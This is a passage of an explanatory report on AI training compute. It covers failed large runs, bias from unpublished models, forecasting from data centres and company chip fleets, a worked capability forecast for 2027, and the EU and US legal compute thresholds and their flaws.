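Developers run small experiments to catch such mistakes before they become expensive. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that a developer wants to be sure the algorithms are right before committing to a large run. According to Patel and colleagues, Meta put some design choices into Behemoth without testing them separately, and nobody in charge settled the arguments over competing research directions. Meta did say it had a reliable way to carry settings such as learning rates over from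 small models to large ones, which helps with a known design but doesn't show whether the design is good.

Experiments can mislead too. Patel and colleagues report that OpenAI saw promising signs of generalisation while preparing GPT-4.5, then found that some of its private test code had been copied from public sources, so the model had partly memorised it.

The evidence on xAI is much thinner. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that the company had tried to "brute force" a result because money is easier to get than better algorithms. This fits the fivefold gap with GPT-5, but Lohn is an outsider and gave no details of xAI's methods.

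Meta's later results may support the view that its methods were at fault, depending on how fast the field was improving. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) claims that a rebuilt pretraining recipe reaches the same capability as Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared the FLOP needed to reach a given level. The two models came out a year apart, and Epoch AI's best guess is that training efficiency across the field improves about tenfold a year, which would make Meta's gain normal progress. If the field improves three- to sixfold a year, the old recipe was perhaps two to three times less efficient than it should have been.

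Staff turnover probably contributed at Meta, though its effect is hard to measure. TBPN Digest (2025), a news summary, says that 11 of the 14 researchers on the Llama team had left the company, and that some former members were publicly noting that they had worked on Llama 1, 2 and 3 but not 4. Losing people who know why earlier runs worked could easily lead to untested design choices. But researchers also leave because a project is going badly, and the summary doesn't say when they left. Second Thoughts reports that key staff have also been leaving xAI.

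A different possible explanation for Grok 4 is that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which may have used half the compute, raised its scores on hard reasoning tests without making it much better at other tasks. Grok 4's results fit that pattern, but they don't show that reinforcement learning caused it.

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort, plotting each model's scores on the kinds of task Meta targeted in post-training against its scores on kinds it didn't. With more reasoning effort, both models improved on the untargeted tasks at a similar rate. But at the same score on targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones. Meta attributes this to Muse Wonder Full's larger and stronger base model.

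If Meta is right, a developer that shifts compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning loses some breadth, and tests in mathematics and coding won't show the loss. But the chart compares only two models, and Meta chose both sets of tasks. Meta's earlier results for Muse Spark are partial evidence against its claim, since accuracy on problems held out of training rose smoothly as reinforcement learning increased.

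### Runs that nobody publishes

Outsiders know about Behemoth only because Meta announced it before it was finished. If Meta had waited, a chart of its models would show Llama 3.1, Maverick and Muse Spark, with no sign of a failure in between. Other developers have probably dropped an unknown number of disappointing models without announcing them.

When developers don't publish their weakest models, compute looks like a more reliable indicator of capability than it is. Suppose that the capability of finished models at a given amount of compute follows a normal distribution, and that developers never publish the worst quarter. The published models then have a standard deviation 73% as large as the true one, and their average is 0.42 true standard deviations above the true average. If the 41-fold spread in Mertens and colleagues' data came from such a filtered sample, the average published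 model would look about twice as efficient as the average run.

The bias could also make the fitted curve too steep. A disappointing large model is costly to serve and embarrassing to a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, so developers may hide large failures more often than small ones. The large models left in the data would then be mostly successes, and extra compute would seem to add more capability than it does.

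Compute used in a failed run can still contribute to another model. Meta used Behemoth as a teacher for Maverick, which has 17 billion active parameters. If Maverick was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its own training would have taken about 3e24 FLOP, a seventeenth of Behemoth's compute. That figure does not include the compute used to train Behemoth.

Epoch AI studied spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai but couldn't separate abandoned models from experiments and synthetic data, so the spending figures don't show how much compute went into the abandoned models.

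The bias from unpublished failures is partly offset because developers sometimes keep a strong model to themselves for months, as OpenAI did with its early reasoning models, and because large public disappointments such as GPT-4.5 attract more attention than ordinary successes. A forecaster can still make a rough correction. If about a quarter of runs go unpublished because they failed, an error range based on published models should be a little over a third wider. The data should also include any run that a company announced and then held back, with its capability recorded as probably below the level the developer needed for a release.

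## Forecasting ahead from chips, data centres and whole-company compute

Forecasters have to estimate the compute of training runs that haven't started, because estimates made after a model's release come too late. They do this from contracts, chip deliveries and construction sites, which give one to two years' notice of how much compute a developer could use, but much less notice of what the developer will use it for.

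### From contract to release

The earliest sign of new compute is usually a contract. Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's report on its IPO prospectus, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that payments to Amazon run until 2036 and that the company can't avoid about 80% of the $518 billion. By November its commitments had reached $895 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. But these sums cover many years, and the prospectus gives no figures in gigawatts, so they don't show how large a single training run could be.

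Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips come into use between half a quarter and two quarters after they are sold. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install its hardware in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year.

| Step | Typical time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buying capacity to receiving it | 12–18 months | Anthropic's prospectus |
| Building a gigawatt-scale site | about 2 years | Recent sites |
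| Chip sale to working chip | 6 weeks to 6 months | Epoch AI's assumption |
| Final training run | 3–5 months | GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 |
| End of the run to release | about 5 months | GPT-4.5 |

Several of these steps overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. After a site starts working, a new model typically takes another eight to ten months.

xAI was faster with Grok-3. In xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company says it built its Colossus data centre in 122 days after hearing that it would take 24 months, then doubled it to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days. The investment firm BOND dates the first training job to 30 August 2024, so construction began around the end of April. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, less than ten months after construction began and less than six after the first job.

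A forecaster could have used those dates to set a ceiling on Grok-3's training compute. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s running for 92 days and then 200,000 until mid-February would give at most 8.6e26 FLOP. Epoch AI dates the doubling to February 2025 instead, which lowers the ceiling to 5.9e26. Epoch estimates that Grok-3 used 4.6e26 FLOP, so the ceiling would have been 1.3 to 1.9 times the estimate. That is a good result for a forecast made before the release, though Epoch's estimate relies on xAI's statements about the same hardware.

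Plans for future sites are less reliable. Lee's December 2025 forecast for Microsoft's Wisconsin site at the end of 2027 implies about 3.6 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same peak speed), judging by the figures for a sister site in Atlanta. About six months later, Epoch AI listed 890,000 H100-equivalents at the site for February 2027 and showed no later expansion. Either Microsoft changed its plans or the first estimate was far too high.

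The owner of a site may not be the company that trains on it. Anthropic now rents Colossus 1, which a forecaster in 2024 would naturally have counted towards xAI's future models. Many sites are also missing from the public data. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

### How quickly the largest run can grow

Since Colossus 1 opened, the computing capacity of the largest single site has grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found a doubling time of nine months. Both rates are slower than the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute.

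Longer training runs explain most of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and 3.3 × 1.4 is 4.6. The two trends cover different years, so the close match is partly luck.

Training time can't keep growing for long, because a shorter run that starts later, with better chips and methods, can overtake one that has been going for many months. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor investment, and that the trend towards longer runs will reach this limit around May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). After that, compute per run could grow only as fast as the number and speed of the chips, unless developers train across more sites at once.

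OpenAI seems to have plenty of room to lengthen its training runs, since GPT-6 Astra's reported run of 90 to 120 days is barely longer than GPT-4's 90 to 100.

### Counting everything a company uses

Forecasters now also track a developer's total compute, because most research spending is for work other than final training runs, including the experiments that improve the next model. It is also easier to estimate than a single run's compute when a company discloses its power use or spending but nothing about its models.

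OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from this capacity by assuming that OpenAI added Nvidia chip models in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, after a delay. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents for 2025. A separate calculation from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000.

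The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Its 2025 estimate relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Google and Meta are harder still, because outsiders don't know how they divide their chips between their AI laboratories, advertising and cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

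| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Anthropic's compute spending is catching up with OpenAI's. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that it was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In 2025 it spent about 42% as much as OpenAI, so if both growth rates held, it would match OpenAI around 2028.

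Spending is an imperfect guide to compute, however. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025 but ended the year with about 68% as much computing capacity. It may have paid less per unit of compute, or added much of its capacity late in the year.

A company's total also includes compute that serves customers, which does little to improve the next model. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference. If the fleets in the table are split the same way, OpenAI has about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and Anthropic about 720,000, and OpenAI's lead falls from 46% to 21%. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used at most 27% of its compute budget to serve customers, so the gap may have narrowed further.

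### Whether the largest fleet produces the best model

In 2025, a company's total compute was a better guide to its models' capability than the size of its largest training run. xAI had the largest known run but the smallest chip fleet of the five companies. OpenAI had the largest fleet and matched xAI's Grok 4 with a much smaller run.

The 2026 results are mixed. In September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Astra two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall ECI, which fits OpenAI's lead in compute, though Fable led on software engineering. On the Artificial Analysis index in October, the best models from Anthropic and Meta both beat Astra, although the two companies had much less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. Google doesn't fit well either. It was probably second in compute, but in May Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) judged it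 behind OpenAI and Anthropic at autonomous programming tasks.

The five fleets are too similar in size to predict how the developers rank. If ten times the compute adds about 10 ECI points, OpenAI's compute lead over Anthropic adds less than 2 points, and its lead over SpaceXAI adds 4 or 5. A year of better methods adds about 8. Whole-company compute is more useful for distinguishing these five developers from companies with a tenth of their compute than for identifying the leader among them.

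### How earlier forecasts turned out

Three well-known forecasts based on compute are now old enough to check, at least in part. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train an AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Her report on "biological anchors" used the human brain and evolution to estimate how much compute that would take. The report's median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040.

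It's too early to judge Cotra's date, but two of her assumptions were good forecasts for their time. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, a 1.32-fold improvement per year, and Epoch AI's estimate is 1.35-fold. She also expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, about twice Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of Grok 4.

She was much further off on algorithmic progress. She assumed that the compute needed for a given capability would halve every two to three years, a gain of 3- to 6-fold over five years. Even the low estimate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year, compounds to 243-fold over the same period.

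In his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow about threefold (half an order of magnitude) a year. He expected the largest clusters to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024, a million in 2026 and 10 million in 2028.

Aschenbrenner's compute forecasts have held up well. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass a million H100-equivalents in July 2026. Astra's estimated compute is 1.9 to 2 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's, while Aschenbrenner's growth rate gives 1.75 for the time between the two models. His 2028 figure looks harder to reach, because the largest site Epoch AI lists for January of that year has 3.7 million H100-equivalents.

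Aschenbrenner also argued that human-level AI was plausible by 2027. His argument depended on comparing GPT-4 to a bright high-school student and assuming that a similar increase in effective compute would bring a similar jump in ability. Accurate forecasts of cluster size are not evidence for the comparison or the assumption.

Epoch AI made a narrower forecast in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024). It projected that training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year, making a run of 2e29 FLOP feasible by 2030. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 gives 5e26 FLOP for July 2025, which matches Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, and 2.5e27 for September 2026, slightly above the 1.6e27 to 2.1e27 estimated for Astra. Fivefold growth would have given 5.3e27 for September 2026, so the slower rate has fit the estimates better since GPT-4. Reaching 2e29 by the end of 2030 would now take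 threefold growth a year.

### If compute growth slows

How fast individual companies' compute grows may soon depend on how fast the world makes chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy.

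*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect AI capability. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, the human working time needed for software tasks that a model completes with 50% probability. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled every seven months.

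Their model starts with two assumptions. The time horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute. And algorithmic efficiency, A, improves through experiments, which need compute of their own, while new ideas may become harder to find. If a company divides its compute in constant proportions, this leads to:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

Here γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute, and λ/β is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of experimental compute. In the brackets, the 1 is the contribution from larger training runs and λ/β is the contribution from better algorithms. Because γ, λ and β are constants, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

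Growth rates are measured here on a logarithmic scale, so halving the rate means going from fourfold to twofold growth a year. The horizon would then double every 14 months instead of every 7. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month (about 167 hours) requires 7.4 doublings, which would take 4.3 years at the old rate and 8.6 years at the new one. A milder slowdown, from fourfold to threefold, would increase the doubling time to about nine months.

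Whitfill and his co-authors tested whether γ is constant by comparing small and large models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. After they allowed for different starting levels, a single slope for all the families and tests explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% when they corrected for overtraining. The curve flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

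They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, models reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Higher targets are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

The historical data behind this forecast can't show that compute caused the progress. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, but so did other things, such as the number of AI researchers. If researchers' work also matters and their number keeps growing, a compute slowdown would slow progress less than forecast. The model also assumes that AI systems won't speed up research without more chips. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, so the slowdown that would test the theory hasn't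 started.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyses METR's public data with new statistical models, notes that a time horizon describes ability at software tasks and depends on METR's particular set of tasks. Month-long horizons are also far beyond the range of the data behind the seven-month trend. If horizons have grown faster since 2025, both of Whitfill's dates would be earlier.

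### A worked forecast for the end of 2027

The Wisconsin site is a starting point for forecasting OpenAI's next very large model. Epoch AI expects the site to have 890,000 H100-equivalents in February 2027 and lists OpenAI and Microsoft as its users.

1. Suppose OpenAI gets between half the site and all of it, or 450,000 to 890,000 H100-equivalents, with a middle value of 630,000.
2. Suppose the run lasts 90 to 165 days, the range estimated for GPT-4.5, with a middle value of 122. With 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, the middle estimate is 630,000 × 2e15 × 1.05e7 × 0.4 = 5.3e27 FLOP. The range is 2.8e27 to 1.0e28.
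3. Compare this with Astra, which used roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents for 90 to 120 days. The new run is about 2.9 times larger (range 1.4 to 6.5), which adds about 5 ECI points. Errors in utilisation or number format cancel out here if OpenAI trains both models in the same way.
4. If the run starts in March and OpenAI then needs five months for post-training and testing, the model comes out around December 2027, 15 months after Astra. At 8 points a year, better methods add 10.

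Astra scored 166, so the expected score is about 181. The table shows how much each input could change it.

| Input | Range | Width in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the site | half to all | 3 |
| Length of the new run | 90–165 days | 3 |
| Length of Astra's run | 90–120 days | 1 |
| Gain from ten times the compute | 7–12 points | 2 |
| Better methods | 3–13 points a year | 13 |

If these errors are independent, the interval is roughly 174 to 187, and uncertainty about better methods accounts for almost 90% of the variance. That range doesn't allow for individual models that do unusually well or badly. Astra scored about 5 points below the score expected from its compute, and allowing for a miss of that size in either direction widens the interval to 172 to 189.

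A forecaster who ignored the data centre would have reached a similar answer. Extending OpenAI's past gains of about 10 to 16 ECI points a year for another 15 months gives a score of 179 to 186. If OpenAI used the Wisconsin site only to serve customers and trained another model with as much compute as Astra, the expected score would fall by just 5 points, to 176.

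## Using compute as a legal threshold for capable models

A regulator who wants to examine the most capable AI models has to choose which ones, preferably before their release. Thorough testing is expensive and can't begin until a model exists, but developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before they start it. Lawmakers have therefore set training-compute thresholds, measured in FLOP, and a developer whose model crosses one takes on extra duties.

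A threshold turns the loose relation between compute and capability into a yes-or-no decision. It can fail by including a model that isn't especially capable or by missing one that is.

### The thresholds and what they require

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. The developer of a model classified this way must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

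Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate a model's total training compute before pretraining starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the compute threshold. The developer can use measured or forecast benchmark scores to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof and its duties continue in the meantime. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

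These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the July 2026 amendments delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not these duties.

The American thresholds are ten times higher than the European Union's. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any planned or ongoing training run above 1e26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Epoch AI lists no model above 1e26 that was released while the order was in force. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 probably exceeded the threshold during training, but they were released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. California and New York later adopted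 the same threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | What counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1e25 FLOP | Pretraining, post-training and private synthetic data | Applies since August 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 1e26 operations | Pretraining and post-training | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 1e26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes | Applies since January 2026 |
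| New York's RAISE Act | 1e26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Largely as in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### What the European total includes

The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Every operation counts equally, whatever the number format, and the developer's estimate should be accurate to within 30%.

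The guidelines also list compute that developers can leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly available
- evaluations and other diagnostic tests
- exploratory research and failed experiments
- training a teacher model used in distillation
- training reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning

Excluding a teacher model's training compute can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick with about 3e24 FLOP and used Behemoth, at 5.2e25, as its teacher. Behemoth's training doesn't count towards Maverick's total, so Maverick stays below the threshold. But Behemoth also had to process Maverick's training text to supply the probabilities that Maverick learned from. For 30 trillion tokens, that takes 2 × 288e9 × 30e12 = 1.7e25 FLOP, which would by itself put Maverick over the threshold. The guidelines don't specify whether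 such probabilities are synthetic data, or how to count this work when it was already part of the teacher's own training, as much of it was here.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes legally responsible as the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 1e25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 1e23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The European Commission uses 1e23 FLOP as a rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes crossing the limit for modifications as exceptional.

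Cursor's Composer 1.5 might be such an exception if another company made its base model, because Cursor reportedly used more compute for reinforcement learning than went into the base model's pretraining. Most modifications are far smaller. The fine-tuning that produced s1 took less than a hundred-thousandth of its base model's compute. OpenAI's reasoning training for o1 brought a large improvement and probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. An outside company that improved a model this much with the same share of compute would stay well under the one-third limit, even though the Commission chose that limit to identify significant changes in capability or risk.

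### Models on the wrong side of the line

Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B was trained with 1.8e25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. In Nvidia's own comparison, it scored 81% on MMLU, while Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, released the same month, scored 84% with a sixth of the compute. Nemotron did better on some other tests, but GPT-4o had reached 88% on MMLU a month earlier. Inflection-2, another doubtful case, used almost exactly the threshold amount of compute, and Epoch AI cited it as an example of a lower-performing model at that scale.

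A more serious problem is that the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP misses some capable models. DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.4e24 FLOP, including its base model, and matched o1 on AIME. OpenAI's o3-mini is small, so it probably took less than 1e25 FLOP too, but it beat GPT-4.5 in mathematics and science, and GPT-4.5 probably took at least 20 times the threshold. Some of these models could still exceed the threshold, because the EU's rules count the compute used to generate synthetic data and Epoch AI's estimates leave it out.

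The American threshold of 1e26 FLOP has a different problem, in that it may exclude some highly capable models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took around 1e26 FLOP to train, so one of the best models of 2025 could fall on either side of the line. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base probably falls below it, although it predicts OpenAI's code about as well as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is above a compute threshold. Of the 25 models with a compute figure on Epoch AI's list, 14 are above the EU threshold by a factor of three or less, and even a well-documented estimate can be off by that much. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but could be above it. A developer can calculate its own total much more accurately, but the regulator then has to trust the developer. An open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk (2026) in *The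 EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, calls for the EU to develop the ability to check developers' claims, including those about compute.

### Why a fixed threshold gets worse

Whether better methods cause more missed models or more false alarms depends on what the threshold is for.

A fixed compute threshold meant to catch every model above a given level of capability misses more of them each year. Training GPT-4 took about twice the EU threshold of 1e25 FLOP. If better methods cut the compute needed at least threefold a year, a developer could have matched GPT-4 while staying below the threshold by the end of 2023, months before the AI Act became law.

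If the aim is to find the most advanced models of the day, false alarms increase instead. GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 160 to 210 times the EU threshold of 1e25 FLOP. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 ECI points, a model trained at the threshold with Astra's methods would score about 22 points below Astra, or around 144. That is 18 points above GPT-4, but below GPT-5 and far from the frontier.

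The AI Act aims to cover the most advanced models, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with them. The Commission confirms that this level isn't fixed. By that definition, the compute threshold is now much too low. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross it in the following months. But a model doesn't become harmless because a better one exists. If GPT-4's abilities were worth examining in 2023, another company's model with the same abilities may still be worth examining in 2026, particularly if anyone can download it.

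### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest defence of legal compute thresholds. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and argue that regulators should use it only to select models for closer examination. Evaluations and risk assessments should then determine which safety measures a model needs. They would let regulators require precautions based on compute alone, as long as developers could drop any that proved unnecessary.

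Compute is a suitable first test for deciding which models a law should cover because a developer can easily calculate it before training, and a cloud company can check it without learning the developer's secrets. It also tracks cost, so a compute threshold mostly exempts small developers. Capability tests and estimates of risk would be better guides to danger, but they come too late or are too hard to carry out on every model. The number of users, another possible threshold, is unknown before release.

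A compute threshold selects models for closer examination, so false alarms do less harm than misses. Examining Nemotron unnecessarily takes some time and money, but a capable model below the threshold may not be examined at all. DeepSeek-R1, which the EU threshold missed, is therefore stronger evidence against it than Nemotron, although the Commission can still designate models that the threshold misses.

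Heim and Koessler also consider the threshold hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute usually gets a weaker model. Distillation weakens this argument, because a developer can train a large teacher model, release only a small student model and report only the student's training compute. The teacher might still fall under the AI Act, since the Commission's guidelines cover some models used only internally if they are essential to a product the company sells.

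One recommendation is to count only pretraining compute, because scaling laws are based on it, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and developers would otherwise have to recalculate the figure after every round of fine-tuning. The 1% estimate no longer holds for models trained with as much reinforcement learning as Grok 4 appears to have had.

### The criticism

In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what thresholds are for and describes the existing laws inaccurately. If a threshold only triggers an examination, it doesn't need to measure risk well. But obsolescence is still a problem, because the threshold has to select the right models to examine.

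A 2025 post by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind criticizes adding up pretraining and post-training compute, because the sum treats every FLOP as equal although reasoning training adds far more capability per FLOP. The sum also leaves out other work that improves the model, such as training teachers and reward models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Developers can also add capability after training by connecting a model to tools. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code makes Claude a much better programmer without additional training.

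The post argues that regularly updating the threshold would be enough if only pretraining methods were improving, but that developers keep finding new ways to use compute, and nobody knows how much capability each one adds. Google DeepMind's staff have an interest in the outcome because their parent company has to comply with these laws, but the post doesn't reject compute thresholds. It predicts that the developers that spend the most on compute will keep producing the most capable models, and says compute can help in choosing which models to examine.

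### Moving the threshold

The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher one to reduce the burden on local companies. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2, both from France, took 1.1 and 2.1 times the current threshold, so tripling it would exempt both. As of April 2026, the Commission hadn't committed to a change. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether the state should update its definitions.

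Anyone who updates a compute threshold first has to decide what it is for. The table starts with a threshold of 1e25 FLOP at the end of 2023 and shows how it changes over the next three years.

| Aim | Yearly change | Threshold at the end of 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep pace with the largest runs | 4 to 5 times higher | 6e26 to 1.3e27 |
| Keep covering the same capability | 3 to 6 times lower | 5e22 to 4e23 |

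The two aims lead to thresholds at least 1,600 times apart. The higher threshold would cover only the few largest training runs. The lower one would cover Llama 3 8B, which can run on an ordinary gaming computer, and if set at its lowest value, it would also cover models too small to meet the Commission's rough minimum for a general-purpose model.

Heim and Koessler expect pressure both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Better methods are a reason to lower it. Regulators should raise it if they learn that the models it covers pose little risk, or if cheaper compute brings too many small developers under it. The right level also depends on how many people would misuse a model and how well society can cope with the results.

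### Testing capability or regulating the developer

Another fix is to add a capability test, so that a model below the compute threshold still qualifies if it scores high enough. This would have covered DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. But a model can be scored only after training, and a developer who wants to avoid the rules has a reason to test its model badly. Testing would also take staff that the Commission may not have. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) describes it as under-resourced. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission's priorities for that year included a review of the compute threshold but ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower. OpenAI's proposal to limit models by their pretraining loss would account for better pretraining methods, but not for reasoning training.

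Lawmakers could also regulate developers instead of individual models, which the Epoch AI post suggests without working out the details. A threshold on yearly research compute would include the experiments, teacher models and abandoned runs that a model's own total leaves out. Based on past spending, a $100 million threshold would cover OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, while a $1 billion threshold would cover only OpenAI of the three. The regulator would still have to separate AI research from other computing at companies such as Google and Meta.

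Revenue is easier to audit than compute, but a well-funded start-up can train a very large model before it earns much. The revenue tests in California and New York also don't bring in capable models trained with less compute, because they apply in addition to the compute threshold. Neither law covers a company that has never trained a model with more than 1e26 operations, regardless of its revenue or how capable its models are.

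To address distillation, the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B to distill R1 cost about $3,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, far below that threshold.
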